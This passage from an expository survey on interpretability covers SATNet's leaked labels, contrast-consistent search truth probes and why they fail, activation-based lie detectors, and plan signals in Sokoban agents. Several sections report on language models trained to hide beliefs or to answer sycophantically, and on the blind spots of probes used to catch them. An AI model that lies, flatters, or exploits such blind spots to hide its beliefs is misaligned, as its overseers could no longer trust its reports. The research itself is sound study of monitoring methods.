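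*Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Chang, Flokas and colleagues, 2020) found in the published code that the system had received labels for the given digits too. The loss compared all 81 cells of the output with the completed grid, including the cells already filled in the puzzle. SATNet passes those cells through unchanged, so if the image network read a 7 as a 1, the loss compared that 1 directly with the correct 7. This is ordinary supervised training of a digit reader, with about 9,000 × 36.2 = 326,000 labels in each pass through the data.

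The fix was to mask the given cells so that the loss covered only the cells SATNet had to fill in. Chang and colleagues ran both versions with ten random seeds.

| Task | Test accuracy, original code | Test accuracy, given cells masked |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku with digits as symbols | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| Sudoku with digits as images | 11.9% | 0.0% |

Masking made no difference to the symbolic version because its given digits were already correct and added nothing to the loss. The same code was decisive on images, where the masked system solved none of its training puzzles either, and its digit reader never did better than chance.

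The original code reached only 11.9% because eight of the ten runs failed completely, even with the leaked labels. The other two must have averaged about 60%, close to the published figure. In these successful runs, the image network first learned to classify digits while puzzle accuracy stayed at zero, and SATNet started to learn Sudoku only after that.

The masked system got no right answers at all, so its problem was in the optimisation, unlike systems with reasoning shortcuts, which get right answers from wrong concepts. Chang and colleagues then tried a much simpler task, in which the network reads one digit image and SATNet only has to match each of ten input symbols with one of ten output symbols. With the same learning rate for both parts, SATNet averaged 19.9%, compared with 72.1% for a network with ordinary layers in its place. With a much slower learning rate for the image network,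 it reached 96.3%, and with further changes 99.1%. Even then, the right answers wouldn't show which input symbol stood for which digit, because SATNet can learn to undo any of the 10! = 3,628,800 ways of assigning them. None of the models Chang and colleagues tested could solve visual Sudoku without the leak.

Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, later overcame this problem by pre-training the system without digit labels. They report that SATNet then reached full accuracy in a setting that prevents leaks, so the 2019 goal was achievable, although the original experiment hadn't achieved it.

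Researchers need to test the claim that a model was trained "without supervision". Reading the paper's description of its data isn't enough, because SATNet's digit labels were part of the completed grids rather than a separate set. One check is to trace every term of the loss back to the internal value and see whether any term compares it directly with a target. Another is to replace the suspected labels with random ones and train again. In SATNet's original code, random digits in the given cells of the target grid would have ruined the digit reader, whereas with proper masking they would change nothing. Confirming that DSP's Φ had no target of its own would likewise require inspecting the training code.

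### Rules that rounding can't recover

SATNet stores its learned clauses in a matrix S, with a row for each clause and a column for each variable. In a hand-written formula, an entry is 1 if the clause contains the variable, −1 if it contains the variable's negation and 0 if it contains neither. After training, the entries are arbitrary decimals, and rounding them seems a natural way to recover the rules.

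Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Reliable Logical Rules with SATNet*, tried this on 4×4 Sudoku, where the trained network solved 99.89% of test puzzles. They rounded S with every possible threshold and gave the resulting clauses to an exact solver. None of the rounded versions solved any test puzzles. When they instead put the true rules of Sudoku into S, SATNet solved only 53.95%.

SATNet's output depends on its matrix S only through the product C = SᵀS, which contains one number for each pair of variables. Multiplying S by any rotation matrix Q gives SᵀQᵀQS = SᵀS, so the individual entries of S can change completely without affecting the output. A single signal's sign and scale can be arbitrary in the same way, but here the freedom is larger. Rounding the entries of S assumes that each one is meaningful, but training determines only certain combinations of them.

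The true rules can even disappear in the product. The rule that one bit is the XOR of two others takes four clauses, with these signs:

```
 1   1  -1
 1  -1   1
-1   1   1
-1  -1  -1
```

If you multiply any two columns entry by entry, the products add up to zero. This also holds when one of them is the extra column of −1s that SATNet adds to represent "true". Every entry of C that links two different variables is therefore zero, so SATNet has no information about the rule.

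Li and colleagues recovered usable rules from C instead. They interpreted each entry as a preference for two variables to be equal or different, with larger entries meaning stronger preferences, and translated these preferences into weighted clauses. An exact solver using these clauses solved every Sudoku puzzle in the test set. They also proved that the translated rules are equivalent to the real Sudoku rules on all puzzles with a unique solution. To keep the rules short enough for the solver, they had changed SATNet to learn C directly and set C's small entries to zero during training.

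## Truth scores found in language models without labels

SATNet's digit reader depended on labels that its designers had overlooked. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a score on a language model's activations with no labels in the loss. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed it as a way to recover a model's knowledge even when the text it writes is false. The score often separates true statements from false ones, but the loss rewards only a kind of logical consistency, which many properties besides truth also have.

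### Pairs of opposite answers

CCS writes out each yes-or-no question twice, once with each answer, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two texts is true, and CCS doesn't need a label showing which. The language model processes both, and CCS takes the activations at the last token of each.

The most obvious difference between the two texts is the last word. To remove it, CCS subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. A linear probe then turns each normalised activation x into a score:

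p = σ(θ · x + b)

Here σ is the sigmoid function. Training changes only θ and b, not the language model. If the "Yes" text scores p⁺ and the "No" text scores p⁻, the loss for the pair is

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two scores add up to one. A probe could achieve this by scoring every text 0.5, so the second term adds a penalty unless one of the scores is near zero.

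| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

To answer a question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. This gives 0.85 for the first row and 0.15 for the second. The answers are opposite but the rows have the same loss, so training can't determine whether a high score means true or false. Burns and colleagues computed the accuracy both ways and reported the higher figure, a choice that uses one bit of information from the labels.

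*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compares activations for true and false versions of a statement, and describes this method as "label-free up to one sign bit". It also notes that someone has to know the facts to write such pairs. CCS does not require that knowledge to write its pairs, because it always includes both answers.

### Accuracy against direct answers

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten data sets, ranging from film reviews to common-sense questions. They compared CCS with zero-shot answering, in which the model answers directly without seeing examples, and adjusted the zero-shot cut-off so that the model gave each answer half the time. The table omits one model, T0, whose training had included nine of the ten data sets. The PCA column gives results for a simpler method, which applies principal component analysis to the differences between the two normalised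 activations in each pair and uses the first component as the score.

| Model | Zero-shot | CCS | PCA | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 65.7% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 77.0% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 60.8% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 68.3% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 78.8% | 89.8% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 70.1% | 83.7% |

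CCS beat direct answers by four points on average, but by less than two when T5 is excluded. PCA, which has no consistency loss, came within about one point of CCS, so most of CCS's accuracy seems to come from the paired texts.

The best evidence that the score tracks something like truth is that it transfers between tasks. Probes trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on other data sets, slightly better than probes trained and tested on the same data set. A score that only detected positive reviews could not have picked out the correct answers to questions about common sense.

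Burns and colleagues also tried to separate what a model represents internally as true from what it outputs, by starting the prompt with several wrongly answered questions. This lowered UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. But correct answers at the start of the prompt had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the unusual format rather than from the model outputting answers it represented internally as false. The wrong answers hardly affected most of the other models.

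### Any yes-or-no property can satisfy the loss

Burns and colleagues argued that few features of a language model are likely to be as consistent as truth. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that the loss doesn't favour truth over any other yes-or-no property of the questions.

The loss can reach zero, its lowest possible value, even when the answers depend only on whether a question has an even number of letters. If p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every question that does, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for every other question, the two scores in each pair add up to one and the smaller is zero. As with the XOR of two digits, more data can't remove the ambiguity.

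A second theorem covers probes whose loss is above zero. Swapping the two scores in a pair reverses the answer without changing the loss, as the first two rows of the loss table show, so we can start with any probe and get any pattern of answers by swapping scores in selected pairs. Farquhar and colleagues prove this slightly differently, by making the second term of the loss symmetric and then replacing p with 1 − p.

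Both proofs assume that a probe can give each text any score, but a linear probe is more limited. If there are fewer texts than numbers in each activation, it can usually fit an arbitrary pattern on the training pairs. The pattern will carry over to new questions only if the activations contain the corresponding property in a form that a linear probe can detect. The sigmoid also never reaches 0 or 1, so a real probe can only approach zero loss.

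The theorems don't determine which of the many good probes training will find. That depends on the language model, the prompt and the optimiser, which Farquhar and colleagues group together as inductive biases. If truth is the most prominent difference between the paired activations, CCS may find it reliably. The proof therefore refutes the argument that consistency singles out truth, but it doesn't contradict the accuracy figures.

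### A random word and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues then tested what CCS finds when another property is prominent. They gave Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, pairs of texts in which the same film review was followed by the label "positive" in one and "negative" in the other. They added the same word to the end of both texts in each pair, choosing "Banana" or "Shed" at random.

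CCS, PCA and k-means clustering all identified the sentiment of the reviews well without the extra word, but their accuracy fell to 50% when it was added. PCA and k-means mostly separated reviews with "Banana" from reviews with "Shed" instead. CCS gave different results depending on the probe's random starting weights, and many of the 50 runs separated the two words perfectly. A probe trained with labels could still identify the sentiment, so the activations still contained that information.

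A word found in both texts can satisfy a loss that demands opposite scores, which may seem odd. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) explains that a linear probe must satisfy θ · x⁺ = −θ · x⁻, which puts the two texts on opposite sides of a dividing plane and equally far from it. If "Banana" added the same amount to both activations, it would shift both scores in the same direction, and the equation would no longer hold.

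But the word can also change the effect of the label. Suppose that, along some direction, "positive" and "negative" give values of +3 and −3 before "Banana", but only +1 and −1 before "Shed". If the two words are equally common, the average is +2 for "positive" texts and −2 for "negative" ones. Subtracting these averages gives:

| Last word | "Positive" text | "Negative" text |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | 3 − 2 = +1 | −3 + 2 = −1 |
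| Shed | 1 − 2 = −1 | −1 + 2 = +1 |

The two values in each pair are now exact opposites, so a probe with a large weight on this direction would have almost no loss. It would also separate the two words perfectly. Truth can produce the same table, with "good review" and "bad review" replacing the two words, because whether a label is true depends on the review it follows.

In a more realistic experiment, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies and gave her randomly chosen opinion of the review. The scores followed Alice's opinion instead of the review. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probe might only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the label. An experimenter could check this by expressing her opinion without either label word, for example by writing that Alice would happily watch the film again.

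The effect was weaker when the prompt only implied Alice's opinion. The task was to identify the topic of a text, and Alice refused to answer "company" because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS runs reproduced her wrong answers on texts about companies, but PCA and k-means stayed accurate. Results were also accurate for a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. In the earlier experiment, the results for this model clearly matched Alice's opinion only when the prompt repeated it several times.

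*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes fixing this by dividing the activations into clusters and normalising each one separately. In the example above, subtracting separate averages for "Banana" and "Shed" would reduce all four values to zero, so the probe could no longer use the word. Normalising would also erase the truth signal if the clusters happened to separate the good reviews from the bad ones.

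### Statements with "not"

The questions in these experiments end with one of two labels. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) instead used pairs such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and trained CCS on activations from LLaMA 30b. The loss was at most 0.013, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. At one layer, the average score was 0.990 for the original sentences and 0.012 for the negated ones, so the probe had learned to detect negation.

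Normalisation was supposed to prevent this split, but these figures come from a probe with a hidden layer of 100 units. In a linear probe, subtracting each group's average gives both groups the same average logit, which makes such a clean split very unlikely. Still, Levinstein and Herrmann report that accuracy stayed close to chance with the other settings they tried.

Probes trained with labels also had trouble with negated statements. Last-layer probes trained on other topics correctly classified 82.6% of scientific statements but only 40.8% of the negated versions. Adding the original scientific statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to 52.6%.

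Levinstein and Herrmann argue that even stricter consistency rules would not be enough to identify truth. A probe could score each statement by the probability that it is "true and commonly believed", and score its negation by the probability that the original is false or not commonly believed. These two probabilities always add up to one, so the probe would satisfy the consistency loss, though a language model may not contain a direction for it.

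Later results on negation are more encouraging. *Truth is Universal* reports that a classifier designed to handle negation classified simple statements with 94% accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95% accuracy. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe. However, it counts a probe as successful if its AUC on those statements is above 0.5, which only requires doing better than chance.

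Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that a probe's accuracy on negated statements also depends on the layer. They trained probes with labels on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the AUC on the negated statements was close to 0, which means the probes almost always ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked well on both kinds of statement.

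A score that measures whether the city and country belong together would produce the reversal in the early layers. It would be high for the statement that Paris is in France and low for the statement that Paris is not in Australia, though both are true. But early layers can't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, which came from layers 52 to 60 of a 60-layer model. Their older language model or more flexible probes may be responsible.

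### Transfer to other tasks and prompts

If a language model has one direction for truth, a probe that finds it on one topic should work on others. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on simple facts transferred well to negated statements and to pairs of facts joined by "and", but poorly to counting. A probe trained to judge how many of two listed cities are in a country had an AUC of only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the activations contained some information about the answer.

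The wording of the prompt also mattered. When the prompt asked whether a statement was correct, the best direction for simple facts was almost at right angles to the best direction without that question. Farquhar and colleagues also found that telling Chinchilla to interpret questions literally made unsupervised methods more accurate. They argue that a real truth detector shouldn't depend on such details. But Burns and colleagues had said that CCS works only if the model "actively evaluates the truth" of its input, and an instruction could change whether it does.

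The angle between two probes can be a misleading measure of their similarity, however. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) note in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that activations in a large Llama model have 8,192 dimensions but vary mainly along fewer than 100. Two probes can therefore point in very different directions overall and still agree in the dimensions that affect their scores. The ordinary angle between two probes explained 56% of the variation in how well one worked on the other's data, while a version that gives more weight to dimensions with more variation explained 98%.

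Ying and colleagues used labels to train probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others, which is the best evidence for a general truth direction. The probes did little better than chance on two kinds of lying, with AUCs of about 0.55.

The first was sycophancy. The researchers asked the model a science question, then asked it again after a supposed expert had given a different answer, and counted a switch to the expert's answer as a lie. But a claim from someone with a doctorate in mathematics is evidence, so the model may sometimes have changed its view rather than lied. A score for what the model treats as true shouldn't flag those cases as lies.

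In the second test, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement broke the instruction and counted as a lie. A score that tracks literal truth should have an AUC near 0, and a score that tracks whether a statement follows the instruction should have an AUC near 1. An AUC of about 0.55 is close to neither.

A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on each. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists alongside more specific ones. But the probe's direction could be a sum of specific ones. If one direction separates true facts from false ones, another separates sycophantic answers from honest ones, and neither varies much on the other's data, then adding them gives a probe that works on both. To show that the direction is general, the probe would have to work on a kind of lie that was absent from its training data.

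A direction from one model can't be applied directly to another, because the dimensions of their activations have different meanings. But different models can show the same overall pattern. In both Llama and Qwen models, probes transferred better between sycophancy and other kinds of truth before chat training than after it. For the largest Llama model, the AUC on sycophancy fell from 0.74 to 0.62.

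### Steering along a truth direction

Ying and colleagues also added truth directions to the activations of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model while it processed 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name.

Directions specific to one kind of data raised the logarithm of the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong answer's by 0.05 on average, which multiplies the ratio by about 1.05. A correct answer half as likely as the wrong one would become 0.53 times as likely, so the wrong answer would still be more likely. The general direction lowered the logarithm by 0.07.

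The effects were largest when the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, and very small when it favoured the wrong one. The directions that helped made the wrong answer less likely rather than the correct one more likely. Steering therefore changed the model's confidence but rarely its answer. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be useful for monitoring even though the model doesn't use it to choose answers. They found all of these directions with labelled data, so the experiment doesn't show what steering along a CCS direction would do.

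### Harder tests without labels

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested CCS, PCA and several prompting methods under conditions closer to their intended use. On solutions to school mathematics problems, adding a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten points. Adding punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and changing the tense by less than two. These results fit the view that the methods find whatever feature is most prominent, and also show that many irrelevant features are not prominent enough to lower accuracy much.

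Most methods predicted political leaning better than factual correctness on statements by politicians and other public figures, even when the prompt was about correctness. This distraction was already in the data; researchers had not inserted it.

Another test varied the share of correct solutions in the training data. If every solution is wrong, the "Yes" texts are all false and the "No" texts are all true, so subtracting each group's average should remove the difference between true and false along with the difference between "Yes" and "No". Yet CCS and PCA did at least as well with only wrong solutions as with a balanced set, and much worse with only correct ones. Perhaps some wrong solutions are more obviously wrong than others, which would leave some variation related to truth after the subtraction.

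The researchers also mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no agreed answer. A good score would be extreme for the mathematics and close to the middle for the opinions. They measured the share of the total variance in the scores that came from the mathematics, which would be 50% if the scores were equally spread out on both. Every method without full labels stayed below 60%. Levinstein and Herrmann had already pointed out that CCS training favours extreme scores however uncertain the model is. For example, scores of 0.6 and 0.4 have a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of 0.0001.

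The most impressive transfer came from a probe trained with labels on a much easier task, judging whether one number is larger than another. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it distinguished malicious computer commands from safe ones with an AUC of 0.87. When at least 99% of the training commands were safe, none of the unsupervised methods exceeded 0.75. On an eight-billion-parameter model, the same kind of probe reached only 0.67. Canavan and colleagues also tried combining labels from easy tasks with the CCS loss, and combining many unsupervised probes. Both approaches helped in some tests, but neither helped reliably.

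Testing whether a score tracks a model's beliefs rather than its statements requires cases where the two are known to differ. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 reasoning models to hold hidden beliefs and verified those beliefs by reading the models' chains of thought. On ordinary models prompted to lie, four lie detectors, including two activation probes, performed better as the models became more capable. Both probes were much less accurate on the 13 models with hidden beliefs. A judge that read the chain of thought still had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on lies and honest answers) of 0.82. Part of its advantage came from Cooney's verification method, which favoured models whose chains of thought revealed their beliefs.

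## Plans in a Sokoban agent, tested by changing them

A truth score is hard to check because we have no independent record of what a language model believes. A signal in a network that plays a puzzle is easier to check, because we can compare its predictions with the network's later moves. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban. They found signals at individual squares that predict moves well in advance, and they could often change the network's route by overwriting those signals.

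### A game in which pushes can be final

In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid and must get every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The player can't pull boxes. In this level, A is the agent, b a box, t a target and # a wall, and more walls surround the grid.

```
. . # # # # #
. . # # # # #
A b t . . b t
. . # # # # #
. . # # # # #
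```

Pushing the near box to the right puts it on a target immediately but makes the level unsolvable. The box blocks the corridor and can only move further in until it hits the second box. The agent must instead push the near box down from above, walk through the corridor, push the far box onto its target and come back for the near one.

The levels in the study had four boxes on an 8×8 grid. The agent uses an architecture that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Before each move, the network encodes the board and passes it through three convolutional layers three times. Each pass through all three layers is called a tick. Every layer stores 32 numbers for each square and carries them over to the next tick and the next move.

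The network has no planning module and no built-in model of the game's rules. It learned from 250 million moves, with a reward of 1 for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for solving the level, a small penalty for each move, and a larger one for pushing a box off a target. Training never compared the stored numbers with a plan. The trained agent solved 97.3% of new levels.

### What one square reveals about later moves

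Bush and colleagues proposed that the agent stores two facts about each square. One is the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the other is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. In the solution above, the near box's square starts with the push direction "down". After that push, the direction becomes "right", because the agent will later push the box back onto the square and then off it towards the target.

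The researchers let the agent finish each level and worked out the correct values from what it had done. They then trained linear probes to predict a square's values from the 32 numbers stored there. Control probes received the board instead. On about 90% of squares no box will be pushed off again, so a probe that always answered "never" would have high accuracy. The researchers therefore averaged the F1 scores for the five values.

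| Input to the probe | Agent's next step onto the square | Next push off the square |
|---|---|---|
| Board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Board, 3×3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Layer 1, one square | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Layer 2, one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Layer 3, one square | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Layer 2, 3×3 squares | 0.89 | 0.95 |

A weighted sum of the numbers the network stores at one square is enough to predict what will happen there. This is more informative than finding that the network contains information about its later moves, which is expected because the game has no randomness and the trained agent always picks its highest-scoring move. The board and the stored numbers together therefore determine everything that follows. The controls are weak because a linear probe given only a few squares can't search for a route. Adding the eight neighbouring squares doubled the controls' scores but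 hardly changed those of the layer 2 probes.

The same method rejected a rival proposal, that the agent stores a list of moves such as "left in three moves' time". Probes given an entire layer, with 64 times as many weights, predicted the moves one to ten steps ahead only a little better than the controls.

### When the plan should change

If these signals form a plan, they should improve when the network has more time to compute. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks of computation. The probes' predictions became more accurate over those ticks, even though the board hadn't changed.

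A second experiment varied the corridor length in levels like the one above. The agent solved at least half of the levels with 2-square corridors without waiting. It needed one, two and three waiting moves to solve at least half of those with corridors of 6, 10 and 14 squares, respectively. In the longest corridors, the decoded path grew backwards from the far box. Once the path reached the entrance, the planned push of the near box also changed.

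The waiting times alone would fit any method that passes information from square to square, since a signal takes longer to travel down a longer corridor. The decoded paths also show that the signal has the form of a route and that the agent's first push changes when the route arrives.

The researchers also changed levels during play. In all five examples where a new wall blocked the planned route, the decoded plan switched to another route. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in only three of five examples. They suggest the agent may treat some routes as complete and stop searching. These are illustrations in handmade levels, so we can't use them to estimate how often the plan changes in either case.

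An earlier study of the same architecture, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), found a plan that predicted the agent's moves about 50 steps ahead. The agent sometimes walked in cycles early in a level, which gave it extra time to compute. *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024) compares this to a person pacing while thinking.

### Writing a different plan

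A linear probe has one vector of 32 weights for each value it can predict. To make the network represent a value k at some square, Bush and colleagues added that value's vector w to the numbers g stored there:

g′ = g + wₖ

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and another 200 in which one box had a short and a long route to a target. Without intervention, the agent took the shorter option. At every move, they added the "never" vector along the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent or box had set off that way. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of similar size.

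| Layer changed | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The clearest result is for box routes in layer 3, where random vectors almost never worked. The evidence for the agent's path is weaker because random vectors sometimes redirected the agent too. In layer 3, the success rates of the five sets of random vectors had a mean of 27.8% and a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points. Since no rate can be below zero, at least one set must have redirected the agent in roughly 70% of levels or more. The agent had only two paths, so almost any disturbance of the short one may send it down the other. Adding only the direction vector, without "never" on the short path, also redirected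 the agent much less often than adding both. Box routes depended less on the "never" vectors.

Probes predicted pushes most accurately from layer 2, but writing a new box route worked best in layer 3. So we can't tell from a high probe score where the network uses the information.

A more demanding test used 200 levels with a blocked-corridor trap, none of which the agent could solve without waiting. The researchers wrote a single step, entering the corridor, into the agent's plan. This often led the agent to solve the level, especially when they changed layer 2. The added vector contained no instruction about the near box, so the agent had to change its next push to make the later step possible. We would expect this if the network uses the signal as part of a plan, and it is hard to explain as the effect of a general disturbance.

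Writing the correct push of the near box directly into layer 3 worked well, but writing it into layer 2 worked no better than writing random vectors. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts within its plan in layer 2 or just after it.

Even in layer 3, the agent didn't follow the new box route in about one level in five. The network may have restored its old plan, or it may have kept the new one but not followed it. Only the second would be evidence against reading the signal as the agent's plan. Decoding the plan at each move of the failed runs would show how often each happened.

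### One channel for each direction

A probe combines 32 numbers, so it doesn't show whether any single one has a meaning. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked at the numbers separately in another network with the same architecture. They call each of the 32 numbers per layer a channel. Each channel has one value at every square, and the three layers together have 96 channels.

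The researchers inspected every channel and identified 20 that predict box pushes in a particular direction, 10 that predict the agent's moves and 29 that combine several directions. They call these 59 the path channels. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box on that square to the right. Of the other channels, 8 mainly mark targets and other objects, 8 contain the next move, and 21 have no clear interpretation.

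As with other unlabelled signals, each channel's sign is arbitrary, so some channels become strongly negative where a move is planned. Many are also shifted, so the value for one square appears a square or two away. The researchers had to find each channel's sign and shift before they could compare it with the board.

Single channels also made it possible to examine the weights that connect them. Each set of weights is a kernel, a small grid that determines how nearby values in one channel affect another. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the network builds a plan as follows:

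1. Kernels that respond to the board start path segments at boxes and targets.
2. Extension kernels lengthen each segment by a square, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning.
3. Walls produce negative values, which the extension kernels spread back along a blocked path until it disappears.
4. Where several directions compete at one square, their channels suppress one another until the strongest is left.

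Suppose a box on square 1 of a straight row must reach a target on square 6. The "box right" channel might start with high values at squares 1 and 5. One extension adds squares 2 and 4, and the next adds square 3, which completes the route.

Some channels predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and others predict moves 10 to 50 steps ahead, so the network can store two plans for the same square. If one box will move right across it and another will later move down across it, a long-term channel stores the second push. After the first push, a short-term "box down" channel becomes active.

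### Testing the account of the channels

Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the network depends on the path channels by erasing the values stored in them before each move and letting the network recompute them from the current board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they erased the 37 other channels and by 41.3% when they erased a random 37 of the path channels, so the larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference. The network still solved many levels without a stored path, presumably by computing enough of a new one at each move.

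The researchers then edited channels to make the agent take a different move from the one it had chosen, and tested this on 10,000 moves.

| What they edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels for the next move | 98.9% to 99.7% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Probe direction for box movement | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Probe direction for agent movement | 20.7% |

The near-perfect results in the first row are the least surprising, because those channels are close to the output. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* argues that the probes did worse because they also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The advantage of single channels is within the margin of error for box movement and much larger for the agent's own moves, although even there the edits worked only about half the time. One reason is that the agent-movement channels affect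 the next move only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test also included cases where it was.

Other experiments tested individual steps of the mechanism. In a level with two equally good routes, one normally became inactive within two moves. When the researchers removed the kernels through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, both routes stayed active.

To test the role of negative values, they looked for squares where a planned move had suddenly weakened next to a negative value, then made that value positive. The planned move kept its strength in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels, but only 48.9% in short-term channels. They attribute the lower figure to negative values that have other functions in short-term channels, such as suppressing a competing direction. Repeating the test without those cases would check this explanation.

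The agent usually takes the shortest route. If the mechanism is right, short routes win only because their two ends meet sooner, which was its most surprising prediction. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly built routes of 13 and 7 squares, each lacking its last two squares. The agent took the longer one. When the long route lacked three squares and the short one two, it took the short one. The test used a single handmade level, but it helps distinguish whether a strong path signal means that a route is short or that its ends meet sooner, two interpretations that agree in ordinary play.

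The mechanism also suggested a way to fix failures on grids much larger than those used in training, where path values faded before the two ends could meet. Multiplying the weights that update the stored values by 1.2 raised the largest solvable version of a zigzag level from 15×15 to 25×25. It also let the agent solve a different level at 40×40. (The main text gives the factor for that level as 1.4, but according to the appendix, 1.4 made the plan get stuck in a loop.) Strengthening only the path channels' kernels worked less well, so extending long paths must also depend on weights that the simple account leaves out.

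These experiments test much more than comparing solvable and unsolvable levels could. The plan interpretation predicts each square's value, when that value should change, and what the agent will do after someone overwrites it. Researchers haven't yet run comparable interventions on DSP's node scores.

### How much the plan explains

The channel labels only partly describe the stored values. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to reconstruct each channel from the positions of objects and the agent's future moves. For box-movement channels, the reconstructed and actual values had a correlation of 0.66, so the reconstruction explained about 44% of the variance. Positions alone gave correlations below 0.20, so including future moves clearly improved the reconstruction. But the channels also contain rejected routes and half-finished plans, which the reconstruction left out.

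Some behaviour remains unexplained. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and returns to the first, and the mechanism doesn't predict when the agent will switch. Moving the agent's starting position by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle, can also change the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

Four more networks with the same design, trained separately, also developed path channels and extension kernels, and most of them had the pattern of competing directions. Bush and colleagues found plans in other designs too, including a network with 24 layers and no memory between moves. Writing a plan into that network worked best in the first layer, although probes were more accurate in later layers.

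Results for a simplified Pac-Man game were much less clear. Probes detected little sign of the step directions that had worked in Sokoban. After trying alternatives, the researchers could decode which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 moves. They suspect this information only correlates with what the agent uses, since its plans often seemed to end at a pill or a ghost rather than after a fixed number of moves. They report no interventions for this game.

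In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (October 2026), Du and Chung had groups of AI agents reinvestigate the Sokoban question. Chung had also worked on the 2025 study. The agents received a trained network but not the earlier findings, and they had no web access. They recovered an average of 8.33 of 11 findings over three runs. They did better at probing than at explaining how plans form or at changing them, and they did not discover that the network searches from both ends.

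This is only weak independent confirmation, because the 2025 paper may have been in the language models' training data. Memorization can't fully explain the result, though, since other research systems using the same models recovered only 6% to 19% of the findings. Du and Chung attribute much of that gap to the choice of what to probe for. The less successful systems settled early on unsuitable properties, so they had no usable plan signal to change.

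## What probes and interventions show on random labels and random networks

In the Sokoban experiments, even random vectors sometimes redirected the agent, so the success rate of the probe vectors meant little unless compared with that of the random ones. Other researchers have tried probes and interventions on random labels, or on networks with random weights. Several methods found a great deal in these tests, although a method that detects learned meanings should find nothing.

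### Random labels for words

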